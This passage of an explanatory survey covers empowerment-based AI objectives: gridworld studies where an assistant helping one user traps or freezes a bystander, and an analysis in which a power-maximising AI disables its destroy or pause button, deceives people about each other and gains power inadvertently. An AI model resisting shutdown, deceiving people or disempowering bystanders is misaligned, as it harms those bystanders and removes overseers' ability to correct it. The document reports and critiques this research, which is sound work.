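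A smaller, invented layout shows how this can happen. In it, the assistant (A) can push boxes but not pull them. The user (U) stands in an alcove with a box (X) in front of it, and the bystander (B) stands at the end of a short corridor that opens into the same room.

```
Start         After help
######        ######
##A..#        ##...#
#UX..#        #U..A#
##...#        ##X..#
##B###        ##B###
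##.###        ##.###
######        ######
```

Suppose the assistant counts the cells the user can reach within two steps. At the start, the user can reach only the alcove (0 bits), and the bystander can reach four cells (2 bits).

1. The assistant pushes the box down. The box now blocks the corridor, so the bystander can reach only two cells, or 1 bit. The user is still stuck, because the assistant is standing where the box was.
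2. The assistant steps to the right. The user can now reach three cells, or 1.58 bits.
3. The assistant steps to the right again. The user can reach four cells, or 2 bits.

The assistant could instead walk around the box and push it up into the corner. The user would again end with 2 bits, and the bystander would have 2.32, more than at the start. But this takes seven moves, four more than the first plan, and an assistant that counts only the user's options has no reason to make the user wait. After the first plan, nobody can free the bystander, because the assistant would have to push the box from inside the corridor, and the box blocks the entrance.

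In the fourth example grid, the assistant can help the user by acting on the bystander directly. During training it used the freeze action more and more, and the user's empowerment rose as it did, although Yang and colleagues had not rewarded freezing. Freezing probably helps because a moving bystander gets in the user's way. Suppose the user chooses by coin toss between staying put and stepping into an empty cell. If the cell stays empty, the choice gives 1 bit of information about where the user ends up. If half the time the bystander takes the cell first, the choice gives only 0.31 bits. Freezing the bystander somewhere else restores the full bit.

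### How often it happens

In each of the four example grids, all four objectives led the assistant to disempower the bystander to a statistically significant degree. Yang and colleagues had designed these grids by hand. To check whether the result depended on where people wanted to go, they moved the key and the goal in the first grid and kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations, even when the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there.

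The 96% rate applies to one floor plan with a hallway that a box can block. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a lower rate for the randomly generated layouts of the second version, where the assistant measurably reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts.

| Layouts | What the assistant maximised | Effect on the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Four designed by hand | Each of four measures of the user's options | Disempowered in all four |
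| 110 variations of one of them | User's empowerment | Disempowered in 106 |
| Randomly generated | User's empowerment | Disempowered in 27–56% |
| The 106 variations with disempowerment | User's and bystander's empowerment, added together | Better off in about half, little change in the rest |

The 27% to 56% figure is a share of layouts, so it does not measure how much empowerment the bystanders lost. The share also depends on how the program generates layouts. The program places walls at random, then starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes next to it. It keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. The user therefore needs help from the start, while the bystander has a clear path that could be blocked. These are good conditions for finding the problem, but the rate in homes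 or hospitals could be much lower or higher.

Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person or robot can pass through at a time. The user does not have to start out trapped, but the researchers chose trapped starts to make the contrast as clear as possible.

### More capable assistants

A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The assistant that could only push boxes disempowered the bystander about as much as the one that could also pull them, though it raised the user's empowerment less.

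New abilities can give an assistant harmless ways to help as well as harmful ones. In the invented layout, an assistant with no body could slide the box two cells to the right, against the far wall. The user and the bystander could then each reach five cells, which gives each of them 2.32 bits of empowerment. The user gets only 2 bits if the box blocks the corridor, so an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment would choose the harmless plan. If the assistant could also freeze people, it would again have a reason to harm the bystander.

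This makes it hard to protect bystanders by limiting what an assistant can do. Yang and colleagues suggest that such limits may prevent side effects only by preventing help. The result in their push-only grid was worse, because the limit reduced the help without preventing the side effect.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment:

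E(user) + E(bystander).

Yang and colleagues call this sum joint empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose measure was instead the capacity of the channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state. Yang and colleagues tested the sum on the 106 variations in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They had expected it to fall short as a remedy, but it worked better than they predicted.

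In about half of these layouts, the bystander's empowerment now rose during training. The paper gives the share as 52% in the main text but as 51 of 106, or 48%, in the first version's appendix. Where it rose, the bystander ended with 2.08% more empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. In the other layouts, the bystander ended with 0.59% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new assistant therefore mostly stopped harming the bystander but did little to empower them.

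The appendix still labels the bystander as disempowered in the other 55 layouts, because the first version's definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small. A rate based on that definition can include cases where the bystander lost almost nothing. The drops in the example grids are more convincing because the bystander's reward also fell.

Across the 106 variations, the user earned significantly less reward with this improvement than with an assistant devoted to them alone, and the bystander earned significantly more. In the original version of the grid, both people were still better off than with a random assistant. The researchers' earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), described extensions that could empower one person without harming another. The full paper is more cautious and describes joint empowerment as a trade-off.

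In the invented layout, blocking the corridor brings the two people's total to 3 bits, and pushing the box into the corner brings it to 4.32. An assistant that maximises the total therefore pushes the box into the corner, which makes the user wait four more moves. Whether this counts as worse assistance depends on whom the assistant is meant to serve. The second version of the paper raises the possibility that an assistant which gives up some of its user's reward to protect other people is better aligned with society, but leaves the question to future work.

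An assistant that maximizes the sum of the two scores can still harm the bystander. Suppose the assistant can't reach the other side of the box. The total is 2 bits if it does nothing and 3 if it blocks the corridor, so it still traps the bystander, who loses 1 bit while the user gains 2. The sum allows any loss to one person as long as somebody else gains more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead gives more weight to whoever has less power.

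Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in a crowded place. They suggest combining empowerment with social norms or with inferences about people's general goals. A norm against blocking doorways would have prevented much of the harm in these grids, but someone would have to supply it, and the measures were supposed to work without such knowledge.

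### Whether empowerment is the cause

The results suggest that the harm comes mainly from leaving the bystander out of the assistant's objective. The harm occurred with four different measures of the user's options, and it mostly disappeared when the assistant applied one of those measures to both people. The paper's title changed in line with this reading, from naming empowerment as the cause to naming assistance to one person.

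An assistant could disempower the bystander even if it knew exactly what its user wanted. The second version of Disempower-Grid includes such an assistant, which sees the user's goal and tries to make the user more likely to reach it. In the invented layout, this assistant would also block the corridor if the user's goal was somewhere in the room, because that would free the user four moves sooner. It would spare the bystander only if the user needed to go into the corridor.

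But empowerment seems to make the problem worse in one way. An assistant helping the user reach a known goal has nothing more to gain once the user has a clear path to it. An assistant that maximises the user's options can still gain from clearing cells the user will never visit, or from freezing a bystander who might someday be in the way. It can therefore come into conflict with other people over space its user does not need. Maximising the sum of two people's empowerment has the same fault, and may hold back the user's progress to preserve options the bystander has no use for.

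Supporters of these measures have argued that using them is safer than guessing someone's goal, because a wrong guess can do damage. Yang and colleagues show that this advantage applies only to the person whose options the assistant counts. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who does research on assistive robots, has observed that patients won't regularly use a device unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier. The caregiver is a bystander in Yang and colleagues' terms, so an assistant that neglects bystanders could harm its user too.

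### Gradual disempowerment

Yang and colleagues connect their result to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues warn that step-by-step AI development could lead humanity to lose control over its own future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues summarise the concern as an erosion of human control through many transfers that each seem unremarkable. In the gridworld, a bystander can lose influence to an assistant that nobody designed to take it, which supports one part of this concern. The gridworld does not show such losses accumulating across a society. Each episode lasts 50 steps, the assistant serves one person, and the bystander cannot complain, change the rules or get an assistant of their own. It also leaves out competition, which the LessWrong essay *human empowerment in an ai society* says often drives disempowerment. Evidence about gradual change would have to come from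 following real people over time. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and recommend studying many sessions together to detect compounding effects, but their work concerns the people who use an assistant, not the people around them.

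## A measure of human power built from attainable goals

Channel capacity counts influence that people could never use to get what they want, and adding up several people's empowerment lets one person's gain offset another's severe loss. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham tried to correct both faults. Their AI estimates how well each person could attain many possible goals, combines the estimates in a way that favours the least powerful, and steers towards states of the world with high scores. The objective is goal-agnostic, meaning it does not use the goal a person actually holds. An earlier version, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a small experiment.

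### From goals to one person's power

A goal in this theory is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the left-hand room. Goal-attainment capability is the discounted probability that the person would reach a goal g from state s if they pursued it:

C(g, s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise C(g, s) = γ_h · E[C(g, s′)].

Here s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the world reaches a final state outside the goal, C is zero. With γ_h at 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73.

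To calculate C, the AI needs a model of the world and a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal. The second model can include mistakes, habits, social norms and what the person knows about the AI. Cannell's examples of the password and the fence seemed to need both models. A password the person cannot work out adds almost nothing to C.

Heitzig and Potham derive the recursive form of C from six axioms that leave two functions undetermined. They chose the simplest functions that fit and state that this choice was pragmatic.

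The next layer combines a person's capabilities into individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^z.

The sum runs over all the goals on a list, and z is a reliability parameter greater than 1. Four goals that the person could attain with certainty give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Eight goals, each of which the person could attain half the time, give only 1 bit if z is 2, because each adds a quarter to the sum, for a total of 2.

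In the hall with two doors, suppose the list of goals contains being in the hall, the left-hand room and the right-hand room. Ignoring the discount, a person in the hall has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of power if both doors work. If somebody has swapped the doors without the person knowing, they would fail to reach whichever room they aimed for. Only the hall then counts, so their power is zero, although the channel capacity is still 1 bit. A person who prefers the left-hand room and always goes there keeps the full 1.58 bits, because power depends on how they would act if they wanted the other room.

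Seven axioms determine this formula, apart from the unit and the value of z. One requires the bits to add up when a person faces two unrelated situations, which is why the formula has a logarithm. Another, reliability preference, requires power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Two goals at 60% and 40% contribute 0.52 to the sum, while goals at 90% and 10% contribute 0.82. The AI therefore has a reason to make people better at what they can already do, even when the goal a person really wants is the one that falls to 10%.

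The axiom of neutrality gives every goal on the list the same weight. Suppose the goals are to sit in each of 1,024 stadium seats and to see one's family. Someone who can do all of these has about 10 bits of power, and losing the ability to see their family reduces it by 0.0014 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal so that nobody has to write the list. But then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

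### Combining people

The AI then combines the power of all the people in its model:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(s)).

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each add 1/4 apiece to the sum, so P is 1. If they have 3 bits and 1 bit, they add 1/8 and 1/2, and P is about 0.68. Simply adding their bits would give 4 in both cases. If one person stays at 1 bit, even unlimited power for the other can't raise P above 1.

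Much of this comes from the disempowerment focus axiom, which requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. With the other axioms, it is enough to assume either that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful one. Heitzig and Potham chose these value judgements because human disempowerment is their main worry.

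The formula can provably protect a person's last bit of choice. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k others from 1 bit each to any level cannot make up for taking one person from 1 bit to zero. This protects the person against gains to one other at ξ = 1 and to seven others at ξ = 3. The protection fails for larger groups. At ξ = 1, the AI would take one person's last bit if two others could each rise from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

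The trade-offs are milder for people with many options. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculated that taking one option from a person can be offset by giving two to someone with equally many or five to someone with twice as many. A bystander can still lose power under this fairness rule. In the invented layout where an assistant could free its user only by blocking a corridor, the user went from 0 to 2 bits and the bystander from 2 to 1. If those figures are their individual power, P rises from −0.32 to 0.42, so this AI would block the corridor too.

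Each extra person adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P, even if nobody loses any power. Two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, but eight such people give P = −1. An AI that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer births. The formal model avoids this by fixing the population in advance, but Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in larger settings.

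### Time, uncertainty and the AI's choice

Long-term power, L, combines P over all future moments and over the possible courses of events:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−η · P(t)))^ρ].

Here P(t) is the value of P after t steps, and γ_r is the AI's discount factor. The parameter η makes the AI prefer steady power to power that swings between high and low, much as ξ makes it prefer equal shares. The parameter ρ makes it averse to uncertainty. For instance, with ρ at 1, an even chance of a future worth 3 bits or 1 bit counts as 1.68 bits, less than a guaranteed 2 bits.

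The axioms do not require either preference. They also allow an AI that is indifferent to ups and downs or likes them. Heitzig and Potham chose the signs of η and ρ to get the behaviour they wanted.

Every moment adds a positive term to the inner sum, which lowers the score, so a course of events that ends early scores better than one that continues at the same level of power. The formula in effect treats the end of the model as unlimited power for everyone. A designer would have to represent a catastrophe as a lasting state so that its penalty keeps accumulating.

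Finally, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β · Q), where Q is the long-term human power it expects after the action, adjusted for risk. If β is 5 and one action is better than another by 1 bit, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose the better one. If those are the only two actions, it still picks the worse one about 3% of the time. Heitzig and Potham accept this drawback of soft maximisation because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those aspects to terrible values.

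| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Goals that take longer to reach count for more | Designer's choice between 0 and 1 |
| z | Reliable options count for more | Axioms require more than 1; 2 has convenient formal properties |
| ξ | The least powerful count for more | Value judgement; 1 in the 2025 version |
| γ_r | Later power counts for more | Value judgement |
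| η | Steadier power over time | Value judgement |
| ρ | Less tolerance of uncertainty | Value judgement; 1 allows step-by-step calculation |
| β | The AI picks the best-scoring action more often | Balance between known losses and errors in the measure |

One argument for setting z to 2 fits poorly with the rest of the theory. It relies on a situation where pure chance decides everything and a person's power is as far below zero as it would be above zero with full control. But the theory also requires every state to belong to some goal. A person has therefore always attained at least one goal, so their individual power cannot fall below zero.

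### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in four simplified situations, each with a single person. In the first, the AI decides how many options, k, to put on a menu, where each option attains a different goal. An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as possible, but a longer menu makes it harder for the person to pick the right item.

They model the person as choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(b · value), where b measures rationality. The wanted option has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so the chance of picking correctly is

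e^b / (e^b + k − 1).

Each of the k goals has this capability, and the person's power is therefore

I = log₂ k + z · log₂ [e^b / (e^b + k − 1)].

Adding an option raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when 1/k = z / (e^b + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^b − 1) / (z − 1).

For b = 3 and z = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
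|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

With the best menu, the person gets what they want only slightly more than half the time. Their success rate will be about 50% whenever z is 2 and they are fairly rational, because a more capable person gets a longer menu. A designer who wanted people to succeed nine times in ten would need a z of about 10, and the menu would shrink to two items. So the formula avoids overwhelming people only by the standard the designer sets in choosing z.

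### Asking again and making commitments

In the second situation, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time they are asked. The AI commits to act only after an order and a certain number of confirmations. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. Writing k for the number of matching answers required, the person's capability for the task they want is

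C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q),

where γ is the person's discount factor and q is the chance that the answers disagree. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 10%, acting on the first order gives a capability of 0.891. Asking once for confirmation raises it to 0.964, since the AI now does the wrong thing in only 1.2% of cases. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay costs more than the remaining errors. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys.

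In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had the AI ask for confirmation twice under the same conditions, because their formula left out the discount for the final, successful round. The AI also asks more often when people are more willing to wait. If γ is 0.9999, it asks three times.

The proof covers an AI that cares only about the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham give another reason for asking: it delays irreversible actions, which would use up the person's choice. An AI that valued later power would therefore ask more often. They argue that it would still obey eventually, because an order that never takes effect helps nobody attain a goal, but the proof does not cover that case.

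Commitments address the shuffled keyboard problem. Suppose an AI can do task A or task B, and the person has two unmarked buttons. Heitzig and Potham (2025) compare what the AI might do in a worked example with z = 2.

| What the AI does | Chance of getting a wanted task | Person's power |
|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | Certain for A, none for B | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons by a secret rule | 50% for either | −1 bit |
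| Announces which button does what, and binds itself | Certain for either, if the person is rational | 1 bit |

The secret rule has a channel capacity of 1 bit, but it gives the person less individual power than ignoring them altogether would. (The 2025 version allowed negative power.) The AI gains by labelling the buttons truthfully and making the labels binding, without guessing which task the person wants.

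The general theorem concerns one perfectly rational person, who thinks the AI might do anything it has not ruled out, and an AI that maximises fully. This AI loses nothing, and usually gains, by committing at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway. People who make mistakes benefit less from this commitment. In the two-button example, someone who presses the right button with probability c has a power of log₂ 2c², which is positive only if c is above about 71%. If they press the wrong button 30% of the time, the AI would score higher by choosing a task itself.

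A real AI could not explain a complicated plan in full, so it would have to choose which commitments to offer as buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and finding the AI's best plan for each group. Each goal then moves to the group whose plan serves it best, and the process repeats with the new groups. A household robot might end up with one button for cooking and one for cleaning, instead of two buttons for making different soups.

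### Pausing and destroying the AI

The fourth situation concerns whether an AI would let people switch it off, a question that already came up with Salge and Polani's robot. The AI has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. While it is running, its help gives the person y bits of power over everything else. Without that help, the person has x bits. A working pause button adds 1 bit because the possible goals include both pausing the AI and leaving it running, and a working destroy button adds 1 bit for the same reason. The AI expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

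Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the AI would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because the extra choice a button gives people may outweigh a temporary loss of the AI's help but not a permanent one. The AI would also disable the pause button if it expected to be paused very often or considered its help extremely valuable.

How often is too often? In their simulation, the person has 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without, and the AI tolerates being paused up to about one step in eleven. But their proof raises y and x to a power, whereas the formulas for P and L put them in the exponent. Using the formulas as stated, with ξ · η = 1 and d for the difference y − x, the AI leaves the pause button working only if

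γ_r · p · (2^d − 1) < 1.

The table applies the formulas with γ_r at 0.99. The last column assumes that the AI expects almost no pauses.

| Power added by the AI's help | Highest chance of a pause it accepts, per step | Highest chance of destruction it accepts, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.03% |
| 5 bits | 3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

In the simulated case, where the help is worth 10 bits, the limit for pauses is therefore about 0.1% rather than 9%. An AI that added little to people's power would accept a pause button, but one that added a lot would accept it only if hardly anyone used it. This weakens the claim that the AI would usually accept a pause, especially for the highly capable systems Heitzig and Potham have in mind.

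The AI also estimates the value of its own help. People are most likely to need an off switch when an AI wrongly believes that it is doing good, which is also when this AI would have the strongest reason to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, leading to wishful thinking. They count corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, among the benefits that emerge from the objective, but this AI's corrigibility depends on the same world model that people may need to correct.

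They suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or turn into an agent that minimises human power. This assumption should stop the AI from making people depend on it too much. It might also make a working destroy button more attractive to the AI, but they do not analyse that case.

### Predictions without proofs

Heitzig and Potham argue informally for the other behaviour they expect. If money or other resources translate steadily into bits, the AI would divide them equally. It might give everything to one person when half would be useless, as with an incomplete course of medicine. It would tend to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people plan assuming that others will follow them. It would give someone a dangerous tool only if it thought they would most probably not hurt themselves with it, and would be even more careful with tools that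 could hurt others. As with the fence on the stairs, how much risk a person may take depends on the AI's own forecast.

The AI might also gain power faster than the people it serves. If it does research and publishes everything it finds, but only the AI can understand some of the results, people gain a little power and the AI gains a lot. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power-seeking, and say it is debatable whether it is a problem as long as people's power rises too. They present their objective as a way to manage the balance of power between people and AI, but L has no term for the AI's power. A discovery that gives people 1 bit of power and the AI 20 bits scores the same as one that gives people 1 bit and the AI nothing, unless the AI foresees that its lead will reduce people's power later. Such an imbalance would also make it harder for people to use a pause button against the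 AI's wishes.

The AI may even mislead people about one another. Suppose two farmers share a well and neither checks the meter, but each would take too much if they knew the other never checked. If the AI told each farmer that the other checks every day, both would hold back, the well would last, and both would have more options in later years, so the lie would raise L. This can happen wherever people would be worse off if they understood each other correctly, as in many dilemmas over shared resources. The AI's incentive to make honest commitments about its own behaviour does not prevent this, because the lie is about someone else's behaviour.

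Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. This would give the AI a reason to share its model. The penalty does not follow from their axioms, so a designer who added it would be treating true beliefs as valuable in themselves.

They are unsure whether this kind of deception, or the AI's refusal to be switched off, should count as undesirable, because each occurs only when it raises human power as measured by L. That defence holds only if L leaves out nothing important. They expect that L does leave out something important, so they recommend soft maximisation.

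### What an AI learned to do

Only the 2025 version includes a trained AI. Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and one simulated person in a small gridworld, where a locked door blocked the person's way to a green square. The robot had no information about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would act for each goal. In the second, it learned the robot's policy and the person's resulting power together. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure of the second, because the robot's policy and the person's power depend on each other.

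In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The robot received no separate reward for any of these steps. Opening the door let the person reach a new part of the grid, which produced the largest gain in power.

The result is a proof of concept. As in Du and colleagues' grids, the person started out trapped, so the same help served almost any goal beyond the door. The experiment involved only one person, so it could not test the formula's fairness. It also had no pause button, menu or chance to deceive. The 2026 paper contains no training experiment and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

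### Serving a likely goal or many possible ones

The main alternative to a goal-agnostic AI is an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this design, the AI tries to satisfy a person's actual preferences, but it is unsure what they are and learns about them by interacting with the person. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes people have a true set of preferences that their behaviour can reveal. They argue that people's goals change and that the same behaviour can fit many different goals.

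Suppose an AI can prepare a kitchen so that tea is certain to be available and coffee is unavailable, or so that whichever drink the person wants will be available 80% of the time. The person has asked for tea on nine mornings out of ten. An AI playing an assistance game would prepare for tea, which satisfies the person 90% of the time. A goal-agnostic AI with z = 2 scores tea alone at 1 and keeping both drinks possible at 2 × 0.8², or 1.28, so it keeps both possible no matter how often the person asks for tea. This protects someone who changes their mind but serves a regular tea drinker less well.

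Heitzig and Potham also suggest combining the two approaches by weighting each goal by the AI's current estimate of how likely the person is to hold it, and adjusting how fast the AI learns and forgets. In the kitchen, such an AI would prepare for tea alone once it thought the probability of tea was above 64%. An AI that simply maximised the person's chance of getting the right drink would wait until 80%. The combined approach acts sooner because the reliability parameter penalises the less certain option.

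They also describe a design in which the AI plays an assistance game with one person, and human power serves only as a limit. The AI could take an action only if it did not expect the action to reduce everyone's combined long-term power below what it would be if present conditions continued. The user would get help with their actual goals, and bystanders would get some protection, though the AI could still reduce one bystander's power if others gained enough.

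## Proofs of what each measure guarantees and what it misses

Empowerment and individual power can rank the same two situations in opposite orders. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, prove that the two are linked by goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. High individual power guarantees some goal revelation, and goal revelation never exceeds empowerment. The converses do not hold, because a person can have great influence while events reveal nothing about their goal, and events can reveal the goal completely while the person never attains it.

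### Goal revelation

The proofs concern one person and one robot. The person holds one goal G out of N candidates and keeps it for a window of n steps. The robot doesn't know the goal and follows a fixed policy. Write W for the course of events, meaning the sequence of states from the starting state s to the end of the window. Goal revelation is

I(G; W | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | W, s).

An observer who knew how the person behaves under each goal would gain this many bits about the goal, on average, by watching what happens. If the N goals are equally likely, the observer can gain at most log₂ N bits. In the hall with two working doors, a person who wants each room equally often reveals 1 bit by walking to the one they want, but nothing if they go left whatever they want.

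Ruiz-Serra and colleagues broaden Heitzig and Potham's definition of a goal from a set of states to a set of possible courses of events. This also covers goals such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, or never entering a certain room. They also make the delay discount in goal-attainment capability optional.

### Directed information

Comparing revelation with empowerment requires a measure of how much the person's actions influence events over several steps. Mutual information is unsuitable because it also includes the person's reactions to what they see. Suppose a light in the hall turns on or off at random every minute, and the person calls out what it did the minute before. Over ten minutes, the calls and the light share 9 bits of information, yet the person has no effect on the light.

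Directed information counts only influence that runs forwards in time:

I(A → W | s) = Σ I(A₁ … A_t ; S_t | S₀ … S_{t−1}).

The sum runs over the steps t. Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next state, beyond what the earlier states show. The calls add nothing to what the earlier states show, so the directed information from the calls to the light is zero. In the other direction it is 9 bits. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example of the same kind. It traces the idea to Hans Marko, who began studying two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his theory to pairs of monkeys, and to James Massey, who gave the measure its present definition in 1990.

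The mutual information between two sequences always equals the sum of the information flows in the two directions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses this law to connect empowerment with plasticity, which is how far an agent's observations can shape its actions. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment can conflict. If a person's environment includes an AI, the person's plasticity includes whatever influence the AI has over them, whether helpful, like a good tutor's, or harmful, like a fraudster's.

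Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information that the person could produce by any way of acting, including ways that respond to events:

E(s) = max of I(A → W | s).

Abel and colleagues trace this kind of definition to work by Capdepuy in 2011.

### The chain of bounds

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B(s) ≤ I(G; W | s) ≤ I(A → W | s) ≤ E(s).

B(s) is the attainment floor, a number calculated from individual power. The table applies the theorem to the hall, assuming that the person wants each room equally often and that the reliability parameter z in the formula for individual power is 1.

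| Doors and person | Attainment floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, goes to the room they want | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wrong room one time in ten, tries for the room they want | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Secretly swapped, tries for the room they want | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both work, tosses a coin whatever they want | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
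| Both work, goes left whatever they want | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The bound on the right is the easiest to prove, because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could act, and what the person actually does is one of them. The last row has a gap because this person never uses the second door.

The middle bound holds because the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

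I(A → W | s) = I(G; W | s) + I(A → W | G, s).

The last term measures influence that the goal does not explain, such as the coin tosses in the fourth row, and it cannot be negative. If the person's goal and past observations fully determine what they do, the term is zero and revelation equals directed information.

When the person reacts to events, we can't use the simpler argument that information can only shrink as it passes from the goal to the actions and from the actions to the events. That argument requires that, once we know the actions, the goal adds nothing to what we know about events. Suppose a coin falls by itself and the person then says "yes" if it landed on the side they wanted and "no" otherwise. Anyone who hears the answer can use the person's goal to work out how the coin fell, though neither the goal nor the answer affected it. Directed information avoids this problem by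 leaving out actions that come after the event.

For the bound on the left, imagine an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal the events satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a result from the early 1950s, then limits how much uncertainty can remain. Let e be the probability of a wrong guess. It takes h(e) bits on average to find out whether the guess was right, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, it takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits to identify the true goal among the others. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

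B(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I(s) / N,

where I(s) is individual power. If e is worse than random guessing, the floor is zero.

If the person would attain each of four goals 90% of the time, individual power is 1.85 bits when z is 1. The error is then at most 10%, and the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits. The floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person is certain to attain every goal, so an AI that maximised individual power would also maximise the floor. It might not maximise revelation itself, which can lie anywhere between the floor and the cap.

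The floor depends on z. In the same example, it drops to about 1 bit when z is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, even though the person is just as capable as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set z to 1 in their simulation, and the floors in their worked examples also correspond to that value, so the guarantee looks stronger in their figures than it would be for the objective Heitzig and Potham propose.

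Individual power has no fixed place in the chain. When the doors fail one time in ten, individual power is 0.85 bits and empowerment is only 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal, and z is 1. When the doors are secretly swapped, individual power is smaller than empowerment because the person attains neither goal.

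The attainment floor also requires that the candidate goals be equally likely, that none be satisfied at the start, and that no course of events satisfy two of them. If one did, the observer could not tell which goal the person was pursuing. Real goals overlap, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest counting only the first target that the person reaches. Somebody who fetches a coffee on the way to the library would then count as having failed to reach the library, which makes the floor lower than it needs to be. They also drop the requirement that every state belong to some goal, so a person who can attain nothing has a power of minus infinity.

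### Seven switches and four rooms

Empowerment can be high when revelation is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person is in a hub connected to four rooms, each of which is a possible goal. The hub also has a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or release the switches and block the rooms.

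With the switches released, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, because they can flip any one of the seven switches or leave the board as it is. Over three steps, that makes 8³, or 512, possible courses of events, and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hub throughout, which makes only 13 possible courses of events.

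| Robot's choice | Courses of events | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the switches, blocks the rooms | 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Opens the rooms, freezes the switches | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock them out of every room they might want to enter. Two switches would be enough for the example instead of seven, since over three steps they already give 27 courses of events, or 4.75 bits. The switchboard's advantage grows without limit with more switches or steps, while a person with four possible goals never needs more than 2 bits of influence to get the one they want.

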